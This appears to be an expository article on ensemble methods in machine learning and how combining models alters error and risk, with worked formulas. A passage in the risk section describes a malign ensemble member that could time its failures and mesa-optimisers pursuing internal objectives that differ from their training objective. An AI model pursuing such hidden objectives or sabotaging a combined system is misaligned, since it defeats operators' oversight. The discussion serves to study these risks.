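# Ensemble methods in machine learning and whether combining models changes their risk profile

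## What an ensemble is and how one is built

An ensemble is a set of two or more models that give one output or act as one system. A hospital that averages the risk estimates of five programs is using an ensemble, and so is a bank that lets three fraud detectors vote on each payment. The models are called members, and the procedure that combines their outputs, such as an average, a vote or a unanimity requirement, is called the aggregation rule. People build ensembles mostly because a good one makes fewer mistakes than its members do alone. Whether combining models also changes the other ways a system can go wrong is less settled, and depends a good deal on how the ensemble is built.

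Here, a model is a function with adjustable parts. It takes an input, such as a patient's record or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability of complications or the label "cat". A model that returns a category is called a classifier. Training adjusts these parts automatically until the outputs fit a set of examples called the training data. In a decision tree, the adjustable parts are the yes-or-no tests that lead from the top of the tree to an answer at the bottom. In a neural network, they are numbers called weights, often billions of them. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text.

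Generalisation is how well a trained model does on inputs outside its training data. A model may fit every training example, including mislabelled ones, and then do badly on other inputs. Statisticians call this overfitting.

*Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) gives the general form of an ensemble in one line:

ŷ = A(f₁(x), f₂(x), …, f_M(x))

Each of the M members f₁ to f_M receives the input x, and the aggregation rule A combines their answers into the single output ŷ. The formula doesn't restrict what the members are. In that work they are language models that look for security holes in code, but far more often they are decision trees. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning in surgery, counts random forests in 115 studies, XGBoost in 64 and AdaBoost in 23, all of which combine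 trees.

### Four places to combine models

The formula describes combining outputs, the oldest and most common way to build an ensemble. The members run separately, and the rule then combines their answers. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of neural networks trained from different random starting weights, work this way, and so does a vote among language models. Because the separate answers exist before the rule combines them, an operator can see how much they differ. If they differ too much, the operator can have the system abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or hands the case to a person.

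Builders can also combine models by weight merging, which turns several networks with the same layout into one, usually by averaging their parameters. Only the merged network runs afterwards, so running it takes no more compute than running a single member, but there are no longer separate answers to compare.

A third way to combine models is through the order of training. In boosting, the builder trains the members one after another, each with a focus on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Boosting also combines the members' outputs by a vote at the end. But a member may be of little use alone, because it is trained to correct the others.

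Finally, models can interact while they run. In an agent team, several language models with tools divide up a task and exchange messages, so one member's output becomes another's input. The team may have no explicit aggregation rule, in which case the result is whatever the exchange produces. An error or an instruction from one member can spread to the others before the team produces a final answer.

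A mixture-of-experts network is a single model, not an ensemble in the sense used here, although it resembles one. It contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router that sends each piece of the input to a few of them. Training jointly adjusts the router, the experts and their shared layers to reduce a single error. An expert removed from the network could not do the task, because it has only ever processed internal signals from the shared layers. The experts therefore cannot give separate answers. Several mixture-of-experts networks could be combined into an ensemble.

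### Why combining can help

*Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000), the classic account, begins with a condition from earlier work by Hansen and Salamon. An ensemble of classifiers outperforms each of its members if and only if the members are accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning they make different errors on new data. When three classifiers have unrelated errors, the two that are right will often outvote the one that is wrong, but voting adds nothing when the three are identical because they all make the same mistakes.

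An ensemble can meet the condition, taken literally, and still be less accurate than its members. Suppose three classifiers face eight yes-or-no cases. Classifier A is wrong on cases 1 and 2, B on cases 1 and 3, and C on cases 2 and 3. Each has an error rate of 25 per cent, and no two have the same set of errors. Yet two of the three are wrong on each of the first three cases, so the majority vote is wrong on three cases out of eight, or 37.5 per cent. Dietterich's argument depends on independent errors, and he says that the practical aim is members whose errors are "at least somewhat uncorrelated".

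He then gives three reasons why useful ensembles are often possible in practice. He describes a learning algorithm as searching a space of hypotheses, or candidate functions, for one that fits the data.

The statistical reason for combining models applies when data are scarce. Many hypotheses then fit the training examples equally well, so the algorithm may choose a bad one. Voting among several of them lowers that risk. In the limiting case of Bayesian voting, every hypothesis in the space is weighted by its probability given the data. With plenty of data, one hypothesis usually has nearly all the probability, and the ensemble is effectively a single model.

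The computational reason for combining models would remain even with unlimited data. Finding the best tree or neural network for a data set is intractable, so algorithms use local search, which improves a model in small steps and may stop at one that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Searches from different starting points reach different models, and combining them may come closer to the truth than any one of them.

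The representational reason is that the true function may lie outside the hypothesis space. Dietterich's example is a diagonal boundary between two classes. A standard decision tree tests one variable at a time, so it can only draw boundaries made of horizontal and vertical segments, and it approximates a diagonal with a staircase. A majority vote of three small trees with different staircases gives a staircase with finer steps, equivalent to one much larger tree and more accurate than any of the three.

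### Bagging

Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", is the simplest way to get members that differ. With many separate training sets from the same source, one could train a model on each and average their predictions to reduce the effect of quirks in any one set. Usually there is only one training set, so Leo Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, proposed imitating the others by resampling it. The procedure has four steps.

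1. From a training set of N examples, draw N examples at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples turn up several times and others never.
2. Train a model on this sample.
3. Repeat, typically some dozens of times, with a fresh sample each time.
4. Average the models' outputs if they are numbers, or take the most common answer if they are categories.

The probability that a given example is left out of a sample is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 0.35 for ten examples and approaches 0.37 for large sets. Each member therefore trains without roughly a third of the data, and the omitted third differs between members. The aggregation rule weights all members equally.

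Breiman compared a single decision tree with 50 bagged trees on seven data sets, using 100 random divisions of the data. On a simulated set of waveforms the error fell from 29.1 to 19.3 per cent, and on a set of heart patients from 4.9 to 2.8. On a diabetes set it fell only from 25.3 to 23.9. He suspected little further improvement was possible there, since the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had an error of 22.3 per cent.

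Bagging depends on what Breiman called instability, meaning that a small change in the training data produces a large change in the model. Decision trees and neural networks are unstable, so members trained on different resamples differ, and voting can cancel some of their errors. With a stable method, such as classifying each case by its nearest neighbours in the data, the members are nearly alike. Each has also trained on a poorer copy of the data, so bagging can slightly reduce accuracy.

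Another limit, more directly relevant to risk, is that voting on categories can make predictions worse, whereas averaging numerical predictions over many training sets cannot raise the expected squared error. A large vote nearly always picks the class that individual trees choose most often, even if that class is usually wrong. In Breiman's example, an input belongs to class 1 in 90 per cent of cases, but each tree chooses class 1 only 60 per cent of the time. A single tree is right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, while a large vote nearly always chooses class 1 and is right 90 per cent of the time. If the trees instead choose class 1 only 40 per cent of the time, a single tree is right 42 per cent of the time, while a large vote nearly always chooses class 2 and is right in only 10 per cent of cases.

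### Random forests

Bagged trees are often too similar to one another. If one input variable is much more informative than the rest, nearly every tree will test it first, whatever sample the tree grew from. To address this, Breiman (2001) added a second source of variation in *Random Forests*. Each tree still grows on a resampled training set, but at every branching point the algorithm picks a small random group of input variables and looks for the best test among only those. The trees grow to full size without pruning, and each casts one vote.

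The group of variables can be small. Breiman tried groups of one variable, and groups whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, which comes to six for a data set with 60. The size made little difference to accuracy. On a task of recognising printed letters, a forest of 100 trees had an error of 3.5 per cent, against an average of 19.8 per cent for its individual trees. Choosing variables at random makes those trees less accurate, so the gap overstates what an engineer would gain over the best single tree. A fairer comparison is with AdaBoost, the boosting method described below, which had an error of 3.4 per cent on the same task.

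Resampling also lets one estimate performance without a separate test set. Each tree leaves out about a third of the training examples, so one can classify every example using only the trees that never trained on it. The error rate of these partial votes, called the out-of-bag error, estimates performance on new data from the same source, but not on new kinds of input.

Breiman also proved a bound that puts the idea of "accurate and diverse" into numbers. Let the strength s be the average margin by which trees favour the right class over its closest rival, and let ρ be the average correlation between the trees' results. With many trees, the forest's error is at most

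ρ(1 − s²)/s²

With two classes, trees that are right 80 per cent of the time have a strength of 0.6. If their correlation is 0.05, the bound on the forest's error is about 9 per cent. At a correlation of 0.3 it is 53 per cent, which gives no assurance. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose and used it as a guide to design, aiming to lower the correlation without giving up too much strength. He also showed that adding trees does not make a forest overfit. The error settles at a limit that depends on strength and correlation, so growing more trees of the same kind cannot improve on that limit. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) still ranks random forests among the most popular methods in practice, and credits their fast training and limited need for tuning.

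### Boosting

Boosting grew out of a theoretical question. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a "weak" learner, one that does only slightly better than guessing, could be used to build a learner of arbitrarily high accuracy. In 1989, Robert Schapire gave the first proof that it could. The early algorithms required knowing in advance how much better than guessing the weak learner would be. Freund and Schapire (1997) removed that requirement with AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*.

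AdaBoost keeps a weight on every training example, and the weights always sum to one. (These are weights on examples and have nothing to do with the weights of a neural network.) Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, set out each round as follows. The weak learner produces a rule that does reasonably well on the weighted examples. The rule's error ε is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. The rule then receives a vote of size

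α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

and the algorithm multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and of each correct one by e^−α, before rescaling all the weights so that they sum to one again.

Take ten examples, each with a weight of 0.1, and a first rule that gets three of them wrong. Its error is 0.3, and its vote is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. The weights then change like this:

| | Each of the three misclassified points | Each of the seven correct points |
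|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Multiplier | 1.528 | 0.655 |
| Weight before rescaling | 0.153 | 0.065 |
| Weight after dividing by the total, 0.917 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| Weight of the whole group | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how boosting makes its members differ. The three hard points now have half of the total weight, so the first rule's error on the reweighted data is exactly 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Any weak learner that beats chance must therefore return a different rule in the next round. After every round, the new weights raise the latest rule's error to 0.5 in the same way, whatever it was before.

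After the last round, the ensemble adds up the votes for each class and picks the class with the larger total. More accurate rules get larger votes: a rule with an error of 0.1 has a vote of 1.10, one with an error of 0.45 has 0.10, and one with an error of 0.5 has zero. Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training examples the ensemble gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the round's error. For an error of 0.3 that factor is 0.917, the number by which the example above divided its weights. If every round had an error of 0.3, the product would drop below 0.1 after 27 rounds, so an ensemble trained on ten examples would classify all of them correctly.

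That result is about the training data. An ensemble of hundreds of rules that fits its training data perfectly often does not overfit, although the usual reasoning predicts that it will. Freund and Schapire report cases in which the error on new data kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. Their explanation is that further rounds still widen the margins, meaning the correct class's lead in the weighted vote, and that wide margins on the training data imply a better bound on the error on new data.

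Dietterich compared AdaBoost, bagging and randomised trees on a collection of data sets. AdaBoost often did best on clean data, but when he deliberately mislabelled some of the examples, it overfitted badly and bagging did well. Sensible rules keep getting a mislabelled example "wrong", so AdaBoost raises its weight each round until the later members largely reproduce the error. Dietterich connects the result to his three reasons. Bagging and randomisation sample from among the hypotheses that fit the data, which mainly addresses the statistical problem, and noise makes that problem bigger. Boosting optimises the weighted vote directly, which extends what the ensemble can represent but increases the risk of fitting patterns that are not there. This early result is useful for understanding risk because it shows that two ensembles of the same kind of tree, built from the same data, fail under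 different conditions depending on how the trees are combined.

Most boosting in use today is gradient boosting, in which each new tree fits the residuals, the differences between the ensemble's current output and the right answers. XGBoost is a fast implementation, and *BPE* (2026) lists it with LightGBM and CatBoost as highly optimised successors to the original method.

### Other ways to make members differ

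Resampling and reweighting both act on the training examples. Researchers have also built ensembles by varying the input variables, the labels or the learning algorithm, with more mixed results than the success of random forests might suggest.

Training each model in an ensemble on a different group of input features requires inputs with a lot of redundancy. Dietterich describes a project to find volcanoes on Venus in which Kevin Cherkauer trained neural networks on different hand-picked groups of image features, and the ensemble matched human experts. When Kagan Tumer and Joydeep Ghosh tried something similar on sonar data, removing even a few features hurt the individual networks so much that their vote did poorly.

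Changing the labels suits problems with many categories. Error-correcting output coding randomly splits the categories into two groups, trains a classifier to tell the groups apart, and repeats this with other splits. The classifiers' answers for a new input form a string, and the ensemble picks the category whose own string of group assignments is closest. It still picks the right category when a few classifiers are wrong, as long as the categories' strings differ in enough positions.

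One can also add randomness to the learning algorithm. Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, made the tree-growing program choose at random among its best candidate tests at each branching point. Ensembles of 200 such trees did significantly better than a single tree on many data sets and significantly worse on none. Neural network ensembles usually use random starting weights, which is convenient but not obviously the best method. Bambang Parmanto and colleagues compared three methods on one artificial and two medical data sets, and found that leaving out a different part of the data for each network worked best, bagging second best, and different starting weights worst. These data sets were small and from the 1990s, so they are not enough to show which method is best for modern networks.

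### Stacking

In all the methods so far, a formula sets how much each member counts. Stacking replaces the formula with another trained model, the meta-learner, whose inputs are the members' predictions. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that each member can use a different algorithm, and this is where stacking gets its diversity, because a decision tree, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour method tend to make different errors even on the same data.

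The meta-learner needs to train on predictions for examples that the members did not train on. A member that has memorised its training data looks perfect on that data, so a meta-learner trained on those predictions would give it far too much weight. The builder usually divides the data into, say, five parts, trains each member on four, and records its predictions for the fifth. The builder repeats this with each part held out in turn, until every example has a prediction from a version of each member that did not train on it. The meta-learner then trains on these predictions and the true answers. Finally, the builder retrains the members on all the data for use in the finished stack.

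A simple meta-learner, such as a weighted sum, takes a vote in which each member's weight is learned from data. It may give a weak member almost no weight, or give a reliably wrong member a negative weight so that its vote counts against its own answer. *BPE* points out that a standard meta-learner combines the members in the same way for every input, so a member that is excellent on one kind of case and very poor on another gets a single compromise weight. The weights also create a risk because they reflect how the members performed on the data the builder had. If the inputs change so that the member with the most weight becomes the least reliable, the stack will still give it the most weight. An equal vote avoids this error because its weights are not learned.

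### What combining might change besides accuracy

Dietterich's three reasons all concern the average number of mistakes on new examples from the same source as the training data. An operator needs to know more than that. Suppose two systems each misread 100 scans out of 10,000. One spreads its errors across all patients, while the other misreads every scan from one model of scanner. Their accuracy is the same, but most people would consider the second more dangerous, at least in a hospital that owns that scanner. A system's risk profile describes which failures it is prone to, how often each occurs, how severe each is, and whether failures occur together. Combining models might change all four, and there is no reason to assume that it improves them all or worsens them all.

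One risk is error on unfamiliar data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and a new scanner, a new disease or new slang can cause one. Ensemble members that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. That disagreement can serve as a warning, but there is no warning if the members all give the same answer.

Members can also be wrong together on ordinary inputs. Errors are correlated when members make them on the same inputs more often than independent models would. The eight-case example above shows that even a small overlap in errors can make the vote less accurate than the individual members. A shared failure is also hard to notice because it looks like confident agreement in the votes.

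The third risk is intentional harm. An attacker may craft inputs that fool the system, or one member may be malign, meaning it would produce harmful outputs on purpose or by design, given the chance. The harm a malign member can do depends heavily on the aggregation rule. Suppose two honest members give a transaction danger scores of 0.7 and 0.8, and a malign third gives it 0. The payment may well go through if the system uses the average, 0.5, but probably not if it uses the median, 0.7. If the system acts only when all members agree, the malign member cannot cause an action alone but can block every one. Adding members also gives an attacker more ways into the system.

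The last risk is goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour best explained by a system choosing actions because they bring about some outcome across varied circumstances. For example, a navigation program is goal-directed if it finds a new route to the same destination whenever the old one is closed, but not if it replays a fixed list of turns, even if it usually arrives. The worry about ensembles is that the combined system might pursue an outcome that none of its members pursues.

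Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching when choosing its shape. Most image classifiers are also not optimisers, because they were optimised by training but do not optimise anything themselves.

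A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser in this sense. Training selects it because it performs well on the training objective, but its own internal objective guides it afterwards, and the two may differ. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a program learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so more training in mazes with red doors would not expose the difference. In a maze with a blue door and some red object, the program may competently head for the red object.

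An observer judges whether a system is goal-directed by how it behaves as conditions change, but whether it is an optimiser depends on its internal workings. This distinction matters for ensembles. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser produced by training. An engineer who connects a model that proposes plans to a second model that scores them, and has the system carry out the highest-scoring plan, has built a search by hand. The combined system is therefore an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even if neither model is one alone. It is not a mesa-optimiser, because the search came from the engineer's design.

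## What theory says about averaging and voting

Of the four risks just described, shared error is the best understood mathematically. Short formulas give the error of an average or a vote from the members' accuracy and the overlap in their errors. The results for averages and votes differ considerably, so a reassuring theorem about one can be misleading if applied to the other.

### The error of an average

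Suppose the true answer to a question is y, the members predict v₁ to v_M, and the ensemble outputs their average, v̄. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between the squared error of the average and the squared errors of the members. It starts by splitting a member's error into two parts:

vᵢ − y = (vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − y)

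Squaring both sides gives

(vᵢ − y)² = (vᵢ − v̄)² + 2(vᵢ − v̄)(v̄ − y) + (v̄ − y)²

Now average this over all the members. The middle term disappears, because the deviations of a set of numbers from their own average sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(v̄ − y)² = mean of (vᵢ − y)² − mean of (vᵢ − v̄)²

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' mean squared error minus their mean squared distance from the average, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. If the true value is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14, the average is 11. The members' squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, with a mean of 7. Their squared distances from the average are 9, 0 and 9, with a mean of 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which matches (11 − 10)².

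Since the spread can't be negative, the error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the members' average error, but it can easily be larger than the best member's error. If the first member had predicted 10 instead of 8, it would have been exactly right, and the averaged prediction would have been 11.67. The decomposition also holds for a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Krogh and Vedelsby note that the best weight for a member may be zero if that member is very inaccurate or nearly duplicates the others.

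The formula for the spread does not contain y, so one can measure the spread without knowing the right answers. Because the ensemble's squared error can't be negative, the members' mean squared error must be at least as large as their spread. Wide disagreement therefore means that the members are, on average, far from the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. They trained five networks to approximate a square wave, and at each step added whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed about most. The resulting ensembles had a lower error than those trained on randomly chosen examples, and the results varied less from run to run.

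Agreement proves nothing of the kind. If all three members predict 14, their spread is zero and the squared error is 16.

### Why averages have a guarantee and votes do not

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. It is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the convex loss of the average prediction is at most the average of the members' losses. Squared error and absolute error are both convex.

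Cross-entropy, the usual loss for models that output probabilities, is convex too. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. If one member gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. Their average probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69.

The guarantee fails for votes on categories, where an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose three members vote A, A and B, so the ensemble answers A. If A is right, one member in three is wrong, and voting lowers the error from the members' average of 1/3 to 0. If B is right, two members in three are wrong, and voting raises the error from 2/3 to 1.

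Majority voting can have a higher error rate than its members have on average, but always less than twice as high, because a majority is wrong only when more than half of the members are wrong. With three members, at least two must be wrong at once, which lowers the limit to one and a half times the average. The eight-case example in the previous section reaches that limit, with an average error rate of 25 per cent for the members and 37.5 per cent for the vote.

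### A general account of diversity

The ambiguity decomposition works only for squared error and an ordinary average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended it to many other losses. Their result is about the expected loss over all the training sets that a builder might have drawn:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

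Noise is the part of the answer that no model could predict. A member's bias is the loss of its typical prediction, the centre of the predictions it would make after training on many different data sets. Its variance is how far those predictions scatter around that centre. Diversity is the expected disagreement between the members and the ensemble's output. For squared error, diversity is the ambiguity averaged over training sets.

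The equation assumes that the loss splits neatly into bias and variance, as squared error, cross-entropy and the other Bregman divergences do. It also assumes that the aggregation rule matches the loss, which means the ordinary average for squared error and a normalised geometric mean for cross-entropy. The normalised geometric mean is the M-th root of the product of the M probabilities for each category, rescaled so that the results sum to one.

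Many builders average probabilities in the ordinary way instead. Wood and colleagues proved that this still can't do worse than the average member under cross-entropy, but the size of the benefit then depends on which answer is right. They illustrate the geometric mean with two members that give "yes" probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97. Working out the losses under both rules gives:

| | Right answer is "yes" | Right answer is "no" |
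|---|---|---|
| Mean loss of the two members | 0.194 | 2.355 |
| Loss of the geometric mean (probability of "yes" about 0.90) | 0.109 | 2.271 |
| Loss of the ordinary average (probability of "yes" 0.835) | 0.180 | 1.802 |

The geometric mean lowers the loss by about 0.085 whichever answer is right. The ordinary average lowers it by only about 0.01 if the members favored the right answer, but by 0.55 if both assigned high probability to the wrong one. The choice of averaging method therefore affects how severe the worst errors are, even when the members are the same.

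No such equation exists for right-or-wrong scoring. Wood and colleagues proved that, whatever the aggregation rule, the gap between the members' average error rate and the ensemble's depends on the right answers, so nobody can calculate from the votes alone whether disagreement is helping. In the A, A, B vote, for example, voting lowers the error rate below the members' average if A is right but raises it if B is right.

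If all members of an ensemble are of the same kind and come from the same training procedure, combining them reduces variance but doesn't change bias. Members of different kinds have different biases, which may partly cancel. In an experiment with bagged regression trees on Californian house prices, the members' average bias and variance stayed constant as the ensemble grew, and all of the improvement came from diversity.

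A more diverse ensemble can still have higher error. On images of handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units disagreed much more than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks had lower error because its members were individually better. Krogh and Vedelsby had encouraged builders to make networks disagree, as long as the individual networks got no worse. That condition is hard to meet, and Wood and colleagues conclude that builders should treat diversity as part of a trade-off with bias and variance.

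### Correlated errors and the effective number of members

How much does another member add? That depends mainly on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the existing members. Fix one input, and suppose that each member's prediction varies from one training run to the next with variance σ², and that every pair of members has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of M predictions is the total of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

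[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

This is the equal-correlation case of a decomposition that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996 and that Wood and colleagues relate to their own. Adding members shrinks the term (1 − ρ)σ²/M but does not change ρσ².

One can restate the formula as an effective number of members, meaning the number of independent members whose average would have the same variance:

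M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Ten members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. With a very large ensemble the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even a low correlation soon matters:

| Correlation between members | Effective number, 10 members | Effective number, 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
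| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These figures cover only variance. If every member overestimates by 2 on average, the ensemble does too, and this adds 4 to its expected squared error however many members it has. The formula also doesn't apply directly to majority votes, because their error depends on how often three, four or more members fail together, which pairwise correlations don't determine.

Correlation also affects how well disagreement among members warns of unreliable predictions. When members share the same average prediction, their expected spread is σ² minus the variance of the ensemble average, or (1 − ρ)σ²(1 − 1/M). For ten members, each with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the others, the average has a variance of 2.2 and the expected spread is 1.8. Raising the correlation to 0.9 increases the variance of the average to 3.64 and reduces the expected spread to 0.36.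 An operator could easily mistake this closer agreement for an improvement, although the ensemble has become less reliable.

### Ensembles of very large models

Classical ensembles used small models that could not fit all of their training data. Modern neural networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough adjustable parts to fit every training example exactly, so the old arguments for ensembles may not apply to them. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied this question in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, using random-feature models. Such a model resembles a neural network whose inner layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the final layer. The number of random features, D, is the model's width.

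They assume D is larger than the number of training examples. Many settings of the final layer then fit the data perfectly, and training that starts from zero ends at the setting with the smallest weights. All members train on the same data and differ only in their random features, much as members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights.

Dern and colleagues proved that the average of infinitely many such models gives exactly the same prediction as a single model of infinite width on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. On this account, an ensemble offers no more protection against distribution shift than one sufficiently large model.

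Real ensembles are finite, so they also compared M members of width D with a single model of width MD. The two should be close because the variance from the choice of random features is roughly proportional to 1/D. Averaging M independent choices divides this variance by M, and so does making one model M times wider. Both therefore approach the same infinite-width model at about the same rate. In their experiments, random-feature ensembles and single models with the same total number of features had nearly the same error, and ordinary neural networks trained on 12,000 house-price examples behaved similarly.

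Averaging affects small models differently from large ones. When ensemble members have far fewer features than training examples, averaging acts like ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and can reduce overfitting. The older evidence for ensembles came largely from such models.

The result also changes what disagreement between members means. Because their average approaches the infinite-width model, the spread of their predictions measures how much a single model's prediction would be expected to change if it were much wider. This is different from how uncertain the answer is given the data, though the two are proportional if the random features are Gaussian, as earlier theoretical work often assumed. Dern and colleagues assumed less, mainly that extreme feature values are rare and that the features are varied enough for the model to fit any labels. They found that with ReLU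 features, a type common in neural networks, the spread could differ substantially from the standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty.

The theorem covers only numerical predictions from models with a fixed inner layer, whereas training a real network changes every layer, so it does not prove that deep ensembles are useless. The equality is exact only without regularisation. With a small ridge penalty λ, the gap is at most a constant times λ. Even where the theorem applies in full, it compares an ensemble with a larger single model, so someone who already has five small networks can still gain by averaging them. The result does weaken the claim that combining models is enough to make them safer.

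### The jury theorem

The best-known result about voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of members answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority in a group of three or more is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as members are added. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

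With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. With p = 0.4, the figures are 35.2 per cent and about 2 per cent. By the law of large numbers, the share of members who are right is almost certainly close to p in a large enough group, and the majority is right only when that share exceeds one half.

This p has to be above one half on the question being voted on, not just on average across many questions. If members are right 95 per cent of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest, a single member is right on 81 per cent of questions overall. A vote among very many members is right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the hard ones, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. The vote is less accurate than one member even though the members' errors are independent once the question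 is fixed. On the hard questions, though, the vote would split about 60 to 40, so an operator who sees the margin could have the system abstain on those.

### When one, most or all members must fail

Take five members that each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently. A majority fails when three, four or five of them fail at once, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

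or 0.86 per cent. Now suppose that half of each member's failures come from a shared cause, such as a fault in the data they all trained on. Five per cent of the time, this cause makes all five fail together. The rest of the time they fail independently, at a rate of 5.3 per cent that keeps each member's total at 10. The chance of a wrong majority rises to about 5.1 per cent, nearly all of it due to the shared cause.

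A system may also be built so that one member's failure is enough to cause harm, or so that harm occurs only if every member fails. The probabilities are then very different:

| Harm occurs if | Independent failures | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| any one member fails | 41% | 28% |
| a majority fails | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| all five fail | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The shared cause has opposite effects in the top and bottom rows. If any single failure is harmful, the shared cause reduces the risk, because failures coincide and something goes wrong less often. If harm requires all five members to fail, the shared cause makes harm about 5,000 times as likely. A system that fails only when all five do is then hardly safer than a majority vote, and either is only about twice as safe as a single member.

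The same aggregation rule can fall in different rows of the table for different kinds of failure. Say a bank makes a payment only when all five of its fraud detectors approve it. A fraudulent payment goes through only if all five miss the fraud, but a legitimate payment is held up if any one wrongly flags it. If the detectors err independently at the same 10 per cent rate, the bank would let through one fraud in 100,000 and hold up 41 per cent of legitimate payments. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does. All of these figures also assume that failures are accidental, whereas a malicious member could time its failures.

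### A floor for correlated language models

The shared cause in the table affects either all the members or none. With language models, shared difficulty more often varies by degree, with some questions a little harder for all of them and some much harder. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this for true-or-false questions and derives what happens as the number of language models grows without limit.

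Each member j has a hidden score on each question:

Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

All members share the same U, which can be thought of as how easy the question is, and each member has its own ξⱼ. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution. A member answers wrongly when its score falls below a threshold, which is set so that the member is right with probability α overall.

Once U is fixed, the members' errors are independent, so the jury theorem applies. On questions with a high U, each member is more likely right than wrong, and a large enough vote is almost certainly right. Below a certain value of U, each member is more likely wrong than right, and a large vote is almost certainly wrong. The limiting error rate is therefore the probability that U falls below that value. Turkmen and colleagues showed that it equals

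Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For members that are right 80 per cent of the time, the floor is about 0.4 per cent at ρ = 0.1, 11.7 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 18.8 per cent at ρ = 0.9, against 20 per cent for a single member. In this model the majority vote is the best possible rule, so no other way of combining the answers can get below the floor.

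The ρ in this formula is the correlation between members' hidden scores, not between their errors. When members are 80 per cent accurate, a hidden-score correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.29, so using a measured error correlation as ρ would give a floor that is too low.

The theorem assumes that "true" and "false" are equally often the right answer, that errors don't depend on which is right, and that all members are equally accurate and equally correlated. Real collections of language models aren't equally correlated, since models from one developer tend to share more errors. Turkmen and colleagues tested a version that allows unequal correlations on twelve language models answering medical questions. They had fitted it only to the errors of pairs, but it also closely matched how often larger groups of models were wrong at once. This supports the general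 approach more than any exact value for the floor.

They also proved that if errors were independent, the best ensemble of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. This does not hold when errors are correlated, so they chose members one at a time according to how much information each added about the right answer. On the medical questions, five models chosen this way had a slightly lower error rate than the five most accurate models, 16.3 per cent against 17.0.

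An ensemble can perform well despite correlated errors if its aggregation rule takes their pattern into account. For example, suppose two members each err independently 10 per cent of the time, and a third errs only when exactly one of them does. Two of the three members, and therefore the majority vote, are then wrong 19 per cent of the time. But a lone dissenter is always right, so a rule that follows the dissenter when there is one, and the unanimous answer otherwise, would make no mistakes.

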